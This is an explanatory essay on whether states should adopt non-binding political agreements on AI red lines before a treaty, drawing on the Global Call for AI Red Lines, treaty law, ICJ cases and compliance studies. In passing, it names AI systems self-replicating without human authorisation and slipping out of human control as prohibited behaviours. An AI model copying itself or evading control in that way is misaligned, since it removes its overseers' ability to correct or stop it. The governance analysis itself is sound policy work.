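# Agreeing What AI Must Never Do: Non-Binding International Agreements as a Step Before a Treaty

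## The proposal, and what separates a political agreement from a treaty

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that governments regard as too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some campaigners, scientists and officials propose that governments first settle a short list of red lines in a political agreement, a text that states adopt without intending to bind themselves in law. A treaty, which does bind them, would come later. The proposal rests on the claims that a non-binding agreement is a useful first step towards a binding one, and that governments can agree on what to forbid while they still disagree about what AI is for.

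### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known version of the proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of 22 September 2025. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it that day at the United Nations' 80th anniversary meeting. Two non-profits, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), organised the campaign and still manage it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, was a co-organiser at the launch, and 20 other organisations joined as partners.

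*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers' press release, reported more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations among the first signatories. Nine were former heads of state or ministers, including Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and ten were Nobel laureates. Employees of the leading AI companies also signed, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic. The website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines now lists more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations, with 11 former heads of state and ministers. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI developer Z.ai, which is relevant because much of the later argument concerns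 rivalry between Washington and Beijing. The letter is addressed to governments, so it does not commit any of them to anything.

The letter is four short paragraphs long. The signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen risks such as engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and human rights abuses, and that meaningful human control will become harder to exert. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing international frameworks and AI companies' existing promises, so that every provider of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds (measurable levels of risk or capability at which a prohibition or a duty begins to apply). The letter does not name any red lines. The organisers give examples on the website but endorse none of them, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats,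 which has drawn complaints of vagueness.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA, gave the campaign its slogan at a press briefing on the day of the launch. He said that if nations are still divided over what they want from AI, they "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (Hayden Field, *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, The Verge, 2025). Taken literally, this is a statement about duty. On their website, the organisers add the factual claim that red lines are the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A government could accept Segerie's statement and doubt the organisers' claim, because states can have a duty to agree even if agreement is very unlikely.

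It is less clear what kind of agreement the signatories have in mind. The English letter on the website refers to an "international agreement", while the French version, the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, refers to an "accord politique international", an international *political* agreement. Field quoted the English call with "political" in it, and the same phrase appears in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, supporters' summary of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site. But the organisers' press release warned of what humanity faces "without binding international rules". Journalists combined the two ideas. *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026*, a report by the news site iHLS, described an appeal for a "binding international political agreement", which a lawyer would consider nearly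 a contradiction in terms. The digital policy project CADE used the headline *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*.

According to the FAQ on the campaign's website, the organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers would issue a joint statement launching negotiations for a binding treaty. Both are political texts that would come before the treaty itself.

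The signatories also want the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, which is not what one expects of a non-binding text. In the FAQ, the organisers assign enforcement to a treaty, to national regulators who would license and audit advanced systems, and to an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told reporters at the launch that an independent institution "with teeth" would be necessary eventually. CeSIA's newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, argued for an inspection agency because companies and states will abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call for AI Safety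 and Security, which ten AI companies and six countries signed in November 2026, lacked teeth. The organisers plainly do not think a political agreement is enough, so the most natural reading of the letter is that one sentence covers two stages, with the political agreement first and the stronger enforcement afterwards.

### Prohibitions on uses and prohibitions on behaviours

Red lines come in two kinds, depending on whose conduct they limit. One kind, the use prohibition, limits what people and organisations may do with an AI system. For example, a ban on social scoring forbids an authority from using AI to rate people by their conduct and treat them better or worse accordingly. The ban covers using software for this purpose, not the software's ability to compute the scores.

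A behaviour prohibition limits what an AI system itself may do or be able to do, whoever is using it. The campaign's standard example is a ban on self-replication, where a system copies itself without explicit human authorisation. A system could break this rule even if no user intended harm.

The distinction between prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours affects who must act, and when. A regulator can enforce a use prohibition much as it enforces other laws, by finding and penalising the people who break it. The OECD post, written by supporters of the proposal, argues that this is inadequate for behaviours that could lead to an irreversible loss of control, because nobody could then impose the penalty. It calls for developers to prove before release that a system will not engage in a prohibited behaviour even when a user instructs it to, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show a very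 low probability of failure before switching it on. It also concedes that the developers of today's large language models probably could not prove this.

Many dangers can fall under either a use prohibition or a behaviour prohibition. For impersonation, a use prohibition forbids a fraudster to direct a system to mimic somebody's voice, while a behaviour prohibition requires developers to build systems that never present themselves as human. The campaign's own lists do not separate the two perfectly. They place a ban on *deploying* systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction under behaviours, although deployment is something that companies do. This may be unavoidable, because states cannot make an agreement with software. In an international text, even a behaviour prohibition has to be a duty on governments to stop developers from building or releasing certain systems.

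### What makes a text a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty in force since 1980, sets out the rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. States have made treaties called conventions, protocols, charters, pacts and exchanges of notes, and they can also make one called a declaration.

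A treaty normally takes effect in stages. Negotiators adopt a text and governments sign it. Each state then consents to be bound by ratifying it, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Suppose a government had signed a treaty against self-replicating AI. It would not yet have to enact the ban at home, but it could hardly rush to deploy such a system while its parliament deliberated. A state can end this duty fairly easily. The United States did so in 2002 with a letter to the UN about the statute of the International Criminal Court.

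Once the treaty is in force, the central rule is *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform.

The campaign's FAQ is slightly imprecise on these points. It describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, as a source of binding rules for its "signatories". But a state that has signed without ratifying is obliged only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The FAQ also includes the UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005), which is non-binding, in a passage about humanity's record of making binding rules.

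A political agreement can look exactly like a treaty, signatures included. The only difference is that it is not intended to create legal obligations. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, is now trying to put this distinction in writing. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), a statement by the chair of the commission's drafting committee, sets out the committee's definition of such an agreement as a written agreement among states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law and has no other binding legal effect under it. To distinguish these agreements from treaties, the committee refers to "participants" that "adopt" them rather than "parties" that "conclude" them.

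The committee also confined the topic to documents that contain commitments, which excludes a communiqué in which ministers only share their concerns about AI. It left out private entities too, so the pledges of AI companies are not international agreements of either kind, even where companies and governments endorse the same document, as they did with the Paris Call.

### How courts tell the two apart

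Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the states intended, and they rarely dispute that until one of them wants to get out of the agreement. The International Law Commission has not finished its guidance on how to determine intention. The *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), by its special rapporteur, Forteau, addresses the distinction, but the commission recorded in 2025 that it was still seeking members' views on whether the indicators should become formal draft conclusions. According to the research centre ICLRC, the aim is to help states tell the two kinds of agreement apart, not to convert one into the other. For now the best guides are two judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states.

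The first is *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978). Greece and Turkey disagreed about rights to the seabed between them. In May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and issued an unsigned joint communiqué to the press. In it they said they had decided that the two countries should resolve their problems peacefully through negotiation, and the continental shelf question through the Court at The Hague. The following year Greece brought the case on its own and argued that the communiqué was Turkey's consent to the Court hearing it. Turkey denied that the communiqué was an agreement of that kind.

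The Court said it knew of no rule that would prevent a communiqué from being a binding agreement to go to court. Whether this one was binding depended on its terms and the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn it up. Before and after the meeting, Turkey had spoken of a *joint* submission, for which the two sides would first have to negotiate a further agreement, and nothing in the communiqué showed that the prime ministers had gone beyond that. The Court found no immediate and unconditional commitment to let either side sue alone, so it had no jurisdiction to hear Greece's case.

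The Court reached the opposite result in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), although the document looked, if anything, more routine. The two states had disputed islands and maritime boundaries for decades, with Saudi Arabia as mediator. In December 1990, at a regional summit in Doha, the three foreign ministers signed minutes of their discussions. The minutes reaffirmed what the two sides had previously agreed, gave the Saudi king until the following May to find a solution, and allowed the parties to take the matter to the Court after that. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister objected that he had never meant to make a legally binding agreement. He said he had been willing to sign a statement recording a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution his signature alone could not bring a treaty about territory into effect.

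The Court rejected this argument. It found that the minutes listed commitments to which the governments had consented, rather than just recounting a discussion, and so created rights and obligations in international law. The judges saw no need to ask what the minister had privately intended. He had signed a text containing such commitments, so he could not say afterwards that he had agreed only to a political understanding. The UN Charter requires treaties to be registered with the UN, and Qatar took six months to register the minutes, but this delay did not make them any less binding.

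So the intention that counts is the one shown by the text and its setting, rather than what the ministers had in mind. Governments that want an agreement to be political rather than legally binding have learned to say so explicitly. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a settlement on security and human rights between 35 states from the two Cold War blocs and the neutrals, was signed by heads of state and government but includes a statement that it is not eligible for registration as a treaty. Anyone drafting a political agreement on AI red lines would be wise to include a similar statement, because a list of clear prohibitions signed by ministers resembles the Doha minutes more than the Brussels communiqué.

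### Binding, precise and overseen

*The Concept of Legalization* (Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties of international rules. Obligation is the degree to which a rule binds states in law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how far states have authorized a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each can vary without the others. A text can therefore be strict, or have somebody checking compliance, without binding states in law, though people often call such texts "binding".

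The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, contains a famous example of a legal obligation that is binding but imprecise. In Article VI the parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article specifies no deadline or number of warheads, and more than half a century later the nuclear powers that joined the treaty still maintain that they comply. No inspectorate oversees this duty, although under Article III international inspectors monitor the states without nuclear weapons. The three properties can therefore differ from one article of a treaty to the next.

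The Helsinki Final Act, by contrast, contained a specific commitment that was not legally binding. Its participants undertook to notify one another at least 21 days before military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, and observers could check whether a government had done so.

Delegation can also exist without obligation. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering that no treaty makes binding. Its assessors nevertheless examine each country in turn, and it publishes lists of those that fall short, whose banks then find foreign business slower and more expensive. The Global Call's request for a political agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" is therefore coherent. Such an agreement would rank low on obligation and high on precision and delegation. This combination is unusual, which is probably why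 reporters who saw the word "enforcement" wrote "binding".

A political agreement cannot give inspectors the right they need to enter an AI developer's premises and look at its models. That right would have to come from domestic law, a treaty or the developer's consent.

### After a breach

A state that breaks a treaty commits an internationally wrongful act, and must stop and make reparation for the damage. The injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending another obligation it owes the offending state. If the breach is serious enough, the other parties may suspend or terminate the treaty. A breach does not automatically lead to a court case, because international courts have jurisdiction only over states that have accepted it. Even if a state has accepted jurisdiction, a claim can fail early. When the Marshall Islands sued the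 United Kingdom over Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Court of Justice held in 2016 that the two states had not had a legal dispute before the case began, so it did not rule on disarmament.

Breaking a political agreement is not in itself a legal wrong, so the state that does it owes no reparation. The other states may protest, stop keeping their own side of the agreement, trust that state less in future, or retaliate in ways that were already lawful, such as cutting aid or cancelling a summit. These consequences can be considerable, but they can also follow when a state breaks a treaty. Where there is no court or inspectorate, breaking a political agreement may differ less from breaking a treaty in practice than it does in law.

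### How a non-binding text gains legal weight

The words "as such" in the commission's definition leave open the possibility that a non-binding agreement could still have legal consequences. Fife explained that these might be important, and they arise in three main ways.

Custom is the slowest. These unwritten rules of international law arise when states follow a general practice and accept it as law. A political agreement can help prove that acceptance. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice took governments' attitudes to certain General Assembly resolutions as evidence that they regarded the ban on the use of force as a legal rule. But ten years later, in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court found that a long series of resolutions declaring the weapons' use illegal had not established such a rule, because of the many votes against and abstentions.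 A red lines declaration that the leading AI powers refused to support would face the same difficulty. A declaration with a prominent disclaimer of legal intent would face it too, to some extent, because the disclaimer is itself evidence about what states accept as law.

The route through interpretation is quicker, but it requires an existing treaty. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, whoever interprets a treaty must take into account the parties' later agreements and practice concerning its meaning. Fife noted that some members of the drafting committee thought an agreement need not be binding to count as such practice. If the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention declared together that it covers AI systems designed to help people make pathogens for use as weapons, a court would have to take the declaration into account. Agreement among only some of them would carry much less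 weight. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission to narrow what Japan could do under the whaling convention, but the Court did not treat many of them as an agreed interpretation because Japan had not supported them.

Domestic law is the most direct route. The drafting committee added the words "under international law" to its definition because a non-binding agreement can have binding effects inside a state. The Kimberley Process of 2003, a certification scheme to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds, is not a treaty, but the United States and the European Union both enacted its requirements, so a trader who ignores them there breaks the law. For AI, this route may matter more than the other two, because the conduct at issue is mostly that of companies, while international agreements, binding or not, are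 addressed to states. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on AI social scoring but does not oblige them to enact one. The EU's AI Act does ban it, so a company that sells such a system in the European Union breaks the law.

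## Why states might sign a political agreement before a treaty

Governments that want binding rules on AI could simply negotiate a treaty. People who would rather start with a political agreement give various reasons, which amount to five premises:

1. Governments can conclude a political agreement faster, because it needs no ratification.
2. It costs them less sovereignty, so more of them join.
3. They can revise it more easily while they still understand the technology poorly.
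4. It builds the shared definitions and the trust that a treaty needs.
5. It makes a later treaty likelier.

Speed, low cost and easy revision would be advantages of a political agreement even if no treaty followed. But the organisers of the Global Call think a political agreement is inadequate by itself, so their argument also depends on the agreement laying the groundwork for a treaty and on that treaty following.

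Scholars usually discuss these questions in terms of hard and soft law, but they disagree about what the terms mean. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observed that there was still no consensus years after the concept appeared. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call law hard when it ranks high on obligation, precision and delegation, and softer as it weakens in any of them. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats an agreement as either legally binding or not, and asks separately how much it demands of governments and how closely anyone monitors them. Raustiala's approach suits the red lines proposal better, because the campaign wants an agreement that is non-binding but demanding.

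### 1. It is faster

The argument that a political agreement is faster than a treaty is mostly about the United States, which is home to many of the leading AI developers and has an unusually difficult procedure for treaties. Under Article II of its constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 opponents can block it.

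American presidents have largely stopped sending treaties to the Senate. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that Bill Clinton's administration sent about 23 a year, George W. Bush's about 12 and Barack Obama's about five. Donald Trump's sent five in total in its first three and a half years, and Joe Biden's sent three up to the end of 2022. When a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

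Non-binding agreements need no such vote, and the executive branch maintains that it can make them on almost any topic. Bradley and colleagues built databases of more than 3,000 of them, partly through freedom-of-information requests to over 20 federal agencies. Their enquiries abroad suggested that many other countries have also shifted away from binding agreements.

However, a president can bind the United States in international law without a two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which rests either on ordinary legislation or on the president's own powers. These agreements have become rarer too (Clinton signed about 257 a year, while the State Department lists 62 for 2022), but they remain an option.

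A more serious problem is that a quick signature achieves little if the government cannot then control its companies. In 2015 the Obama administration avoided Congress twice, with the Iran deal and with the American emissions pledge under the Paris climate agreement. It could keep both promises only because Congress had already passed statutes that let the president waive sanctions and let agencies regulate emissions. A president who promised that no American company would release a self-replicating AI system would also need a statute. If none existed, signing first would postpone the fight in Congress until after the signature.

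This is still some improvement. An ordinary bill needs a majority in each house and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate, which is easier to get than the 67 a treaty needs. Other governments could also start to implement the agreement in the meantime. But if a president makes the agreement without Congress, the next president can abandon it without Congress, as Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018.

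Some lawyers think the speed of non-binding agreements is itself undesirable. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reports Jan Klabbers's argument that soft law can provide a smokescreen for administrative power at citizens' expense. The US Congress seems to have shared some of this concern. In December 2022 it passed a law that requires the executive to report and publish non-binding agreements likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. An agreement on AI red lines would probably qualify. The law only requires disclosure, so it should not cause much delay.

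### 2. It costs less sovereignty

When a government enters an agreement, it gives up some freedom of action, which political scientists call a sovereignty cost. When this cost is high, governments bargain hard and at length over every clause. Abbott and Snidal argue that states turn to softer forms of agreement when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is difficult, the issue is politically charged or the gains are unequal. All of these conditions apply to AI.

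Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that states use treaties to make their promises more credible, by staking the nation's reputation on them, and choose informal agreements partly to avoid such a formal and visible pledge. Some defenders of soft law go further and claim that governments will promise more if they do not have to worry about enforcement.

The features that make governments willing to sign a political agreement may also make their signatures worth less. Lipson describes the promises in informal agreements as less visible and more equivocal. Binding agreements can also have little value. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply well with many treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. A political agreement would likewise achieve little if 150 governments signed it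 because it required nothing of them.

The number of signatories is also a poor measure of success for AI in particular. Most states have no company that could build a self-replicating system, so they give up almost nothing by accepting a ban, and their joining does little directly to prevent such a system from being built. The United States, China and the few other countries with frontier developers matter far more. Defenders of the premise can reply that these governments have the most sovereignty to lose, so a softer agreement should help most with the states that matter most.

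A political agreement may constrain states less than a treaty would, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a binding cap on the computing power that developers use to train AI models, with the NATO states and China as parties. If the parties cannot physically halt one another's AI development, Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly for the sake of their reputations. In that case, even a treaty would constrain them less than its binding status suggests, and they would give up less protection by settling for a political agreement.

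### 3. It is easier to revise

Governments do not want to commit permanently to rules about a technology they barely understand. Finke expects their assessments of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than in other fields, and therefore expects governments to insist on a plausible way out. According to Lipson, states choose informal agreements partly because they are easy to modify.

But treaties can be flexible too. Finke examined several arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, but most let a state leave early. For AI, Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when developers could safely go further. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four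 months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This is short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements, but not unprecedented.

A government that only wants to be able to leave does not need a political agreement, because a treaty can include a withdrawal clause. But a withdrawal clause does not give the parties a way to change the wording while staying in the treaty. An amendment normally has to be ratified too, unless the treaty has a simplified procedure for updating its technical details. The participants in a political agreement could change their definition of self-replication at their next meeting if, for example, new models had started to copy themselves in ways that the old definition missed.

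But states could also weaken the agreement at the next meeting. Lipson presents modification and renunciation as parts of the same flexibility, which is awkward for red lines because they are meant to hold under any circumstances. The case for flexibility is much more convincing for the tests and thresholds attached to a prohibition than for the prohibition itself. A government that wanted to be free to drop its ban on self-replicating AI at short notice would not really have accepted a red line.

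### 4. It builds definitions and trust

Before governments can write a treaty, they need to agree on what to forbid and have some reason to expect the others to comply. David Trubek and his co-authors, whose work Shaffer and Pollack summarise, think non-binding arrangements help with both. Officials compare results, review one another's policies and copy what works. What they learn reduces their uncertainty, and the standards can then become binding.

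Theorists differ on why this would happen. In one view, governments' interests stay the same, but they learn more about which agreements would serve those interests. In another, repeated discussion changes what governments want. Either explanation would support the premise. If American and Chinese testing institutes tried to measure self-replication in the same model and got different answers, they would have to find out whether they had used different tests or meant different things by the term. The treaty's drafters could then start from what the institutes learned.

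Supporters of the campaign expect something similar. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* presents red lines as groundwork for compatible technical standards, incident reporting and emergency preparedness. But the post also acknowledges that existing efforts are often voluntary and sometimes lack clear definitions. This suggests that signing an agreement does not automatically produce clear definitions, although it does not refute the premise.

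A political agreement can even leave governments believing they understand each other better than they do. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, which was supposed to set out how the superpowers would conduct their relations. Lipson notes that the text was vague and wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". A joint declaration that AI must remain under "meaningful human control" could easily have the same flaw.

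Trust is harder still to build, because governments mostly gain it by seeing others keep their word. A political agreement gives them no evidence either way if nobody can observe compliance, and it can leave them more suspicious than before if somebody appears to cheat. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration said it would not undercut SALT II, an arms control treaty that the United States had signed but never ratified, as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated. By 1984, Reagan was telling Congress that the Soviets had violated their "political commitments".

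Negotiators can add monitoring to a non-binding text, for example by asking each government to report incidents or by having several institutes test the same models. Whether the agreement builds trust then depends less on whether it is binding than on whether anybody checks compliance, and a list of prohibitions without monitoring would do little.

### 5. It makes a treaty likelier

Many scholars believe that non-binding agreements can lead to binding ones. Abbott and Snidal describe three routes by which cooperation deepens. States may start with a general treaty and make it more precise, start with a few parties and admit more, or start with a non-binding text and turn it into law. The third route might work because negotiators would inherit an agreed text, and a government that had already banned something at home would give up little by ratifying a treaty against it. But Abbott and Snidal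 describe soft law as only sometimes a "way station" to harder law, and often preferable on its own terms.

Shaffer and Pollack think this literature explains only part of what happens. They mainly argue that governments also use hard and soft law *against* each other. A state that dislikes an existing rule may promote a new text elsewhere to obscure or undermine that rule. They expect soft law to build towards hard law mostly where the powerful states agree, and to work against it where those states disagree about who will bear the burden.

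One explanation comes from game theory. International lawyers tend to picture cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players gain if both cooperate but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If this were the only difficulty, governments could agree on a rule first and add monitoring and penalties later. Often governments have a different problem, which game theorists call the battle of the sexes. All of them prefer some agreement to none, but each prefers different terms, and monitoring does not help them choose.

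AI plausibly has both problems. Finke assumes the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones. A limit on the most capable models would therefore stop American companies first, and might give their Chinese competitors time to catch up. The two governments could both fear uncontrollable AI and still disagree about where to set the limit.

Disagreement of this kind would also undermine the first premise, that a political agreement can be reached quickly. Shaffer and Pollack point out that soft law can "harden" when governments link it to binding rules elsewhere. The Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food standards, is officially voluntary, but once the World Trade Organization's rules gave these standards weight in trade disputes, governments had a reason to fight over them. If the United States and China expected a political agreement on AI to become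 the first draft of a treaty, they might bargain over it as fiercely as over the treaty itself.

Supporters of signing a political agreement first can answer that a short list of prohibitions on things nobody wants should cause less of this conflict than general rules for AI. This answer depends on the campaign's other claim, that governments can agree more easily on what to forbid than on what AI is for.

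### When the political agreement replaces the treaty

A political agreement could do harm by taking the place of a treaty. Ministers who have signed a declaration can tell voters that they have acted, and opponents of regulation can say that the problem has been dealt with. Diplomats and campaigners also have limited time, and may spend two years on the wording of a communiqué while developers build the systems it was supposed to prevent. By then, companies and militaries might depend on those systems, which would make a prohibition harder to agree on.

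Governments can substitute soft law for hard law without setting out to do so. John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, in a study that Shaffer and Pollack cite, describe soft law as a second-best substitute that governments create because negotiations on hard law have failed. This partly supports the case for a political agreement. If 34 senators would have blocked the treaty anyway, the declaration did not replace anything. The substitution objection holds only where a treaty was attainable, or would have become attainable if governments had kept trying.

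Judging whether political agreements help bring about treaties requires knowing what the same governments would have done without them. Counting the agreements that treaties later followed is not enough, because governments that already want a treaty may be the most likely to sign a political agreement first. In that case, both would occur even if the agreement contributed nothing.

### An illustrative calculation

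The following example shows how these considerations trade off. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. It measures each strategy over ten years in expected years of full protection, where a year of full protection is a year with an effective treaty in force.

Suppose that governments that go straight for a treaty have a 40% chance of success, and that the treaty would take effect at the end of year 4. It would then protect people for the remaining six years, so this strategy gives an expected 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 years of protection.

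Now suppose they have an 80% chance of reaching a political agreement, which takes effect at the end of year 1. By itself it gives a fraction *f* of the protection of a treaty. If they reach it, there is a probability *q* that a treaty follows at the end of year 5. Without the treaty, they get nine years of partial protection, worth 9*f*. With it, they get four years of partial protection and five of full protection, worth 4*f* + 5. The expected value of going political first is therefore

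0.8 × [(1 − *q*) × 9*f* + *q* × (4*f* + 5)] = 0.8 × [9*f* + 5*q*(1 − *f*)].

This is greater than 2.4 when

*q* > (3 − 9*f*) / (5 − 5*f*).

If *f* is 0.3, the political agreement is the better choice as long as *q* is above about 9%. If *f* is 0.1, *q* has to be above about 47%.

| Protection from the political agreement alone (*f*) | Break-even chance that a treaty follows (*q*) | Overall chance of a treaty at break-even (0.8 × *q*) |
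|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 7% |

The last column, which should be compared with the 40% chance of a treaty by the direct route, allows for the 20% chance that governments fail to reach even a political agreement. The example assumes that they then give up. If *f* is 0.3, going political first could cut the chance of a treaty from 40% to 7% before the direct route became the better strategy. If *f* is 0.1, the chance can fall only to 37%, so even a mild tendency for the political agreement to replace a treaty would make the direct route better. If governments ignore the political agreement completely, going political first is better only if it makes a treaty *more* likely than a direct attempt would. Once *f* is above one third, going political first is better even if the political agreement rules out a treaty.

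The example counts every year equally, which is doubtful for AI. If the danger arises only after year 5, partial protection in the early years doesn't help, and the break-even *q* for an *f* of 0.3 rises from 9% to about 29%. For an *f* of 0.1 it falls slightly, to 44%, because one year of the direct treaty's protection also stops counting. If the danger arises between years 1 and 4, the direct treaty comes too late to help, and even a weak political agreement is better than nothing.

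### Whether governments keep non-binding promises

The value of *f* is at least partly an empirical question, but compliance rates cannot answer it. Raustiala distinguishes compliance, where conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule caused the conduct. A government that never intended to use social scoring would comply perfectly with a ban on it, but the ban would not have changed that government's conduct.

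Non-binding agreements may be less effective than binding ones. A Carnegie Council commentary on the Paris Agreement argues that states take legal commitments more seriously and judge others more harshly for breaking them. Legal commitments also influence bureaucratic routines, give domestic campaigners more leverage, and can at least be used in court.

*Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) is the most useful test of whether binding agreements work better than non-binding ones. It covers 39 European rivers that cross borders, with 43 pairs of upstream and downstream countries, and compares 15 binding and nine non-binding agreements on water quality, mainly between 1990 and 2007. The study measured pollution by the amount of oxygen that microbes consume while breaking down organic waste such as sewage, recorded at stations within 5 km of the border. It compared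 rivers under an agreement with rivers under none by tracking changes over time at each location and adjusting for trends common to all the rivers. It also controlled for wealth, democracy, trade, population density and EU membership.

Binding agreements improved water quality, with a coefficient of 0.302 (standard error 0.089). The scale is logarithmic, so if the logarithms are natural, the pollution measure fell by about a quarter. Non-binding agreements had essentially no effect, with a coefficient of −0.002 (standard error 0.051). Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for non-binding agreements is only about a third of the estimate for binding ones.

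Two of Köppel and Sprinz's other results weaken the campaign's case. The Danube was the only river basin where a non-binding agreement came first, and when they compared it separately with the unregulated rivers, they again found an effect only for binding agreements. They also scored the agreements for precision and for delegation, which covered monitoring and dispute settlement. Binding agreements that scored highly on both did better than all the others, including non-binding agreements with equally high scores. This suggests that legal force has an effect that good drafting and monitoring cannot replace.

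These results draw on only nine non-binding agreements, so it is fair to be cautious about applying them unchanged to AI.

Governments choose the form of their agreements, and one that has just decided to spend heavily on sewage works may be more willing to sign a binding agreement. The method controls for permanent differences between rivers, but not for this kind of change in a government's priorities. The incentives for cleaning rivers and controlling AI also differ. An upstream country pays to clean a river mostly for its neighbour's benefit, while a country that stops its own developers from losing control of an AI system also protects itself. Governments should find non-binding promises easier to keep when breaking them would put themselves in danger.

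Köppel and Sprinz acknowledge that other studies disagree with them. David Victor, Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff argued in 1998 that soft law had changed behaviour more effectively than binding treaties. Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young found in 2011 that compliance with binding environmental rules was at best marginally higher than with non-binding ones, and that non-binding agreements did better at solving the underlying problem. Research on Norwegian agriculture found that adding binding commitments on nutrient pollution to non-binding ones did not necessarily improve implementation. But an earlier study by Breitmeier, Young and Michael Zürn found that legalization made international institutions more effective.

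Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measured. Köppel and Sprinz measured the water itself, whereas many earlier studies measured the rules governments adopted or how people behaved. Ambition could matter as well, since governments may put more demanding targets in non-binding texts and then achieve more while complying less. If AI red lines turned out like the rivers, *f* would be close to zero, and in the example a treaty would have to follow at least 60% of the time. If the 2011 findings are the better guide, *f* could be well above one third, and the political agreement would be worth having even without a treaty.

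## How forbidding some things differs from agreeing on goals

The campaign's other claim is that states can agree on what to forbid while they still disagree about what AI is for. This claim concerns the content of an agreement rather than its legal force. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* fairly summarized the approach as working out which extreme cases everybody thinks are bad and agreeing on those. Philosophers and lawyers have defended the idea behind it in other settings.

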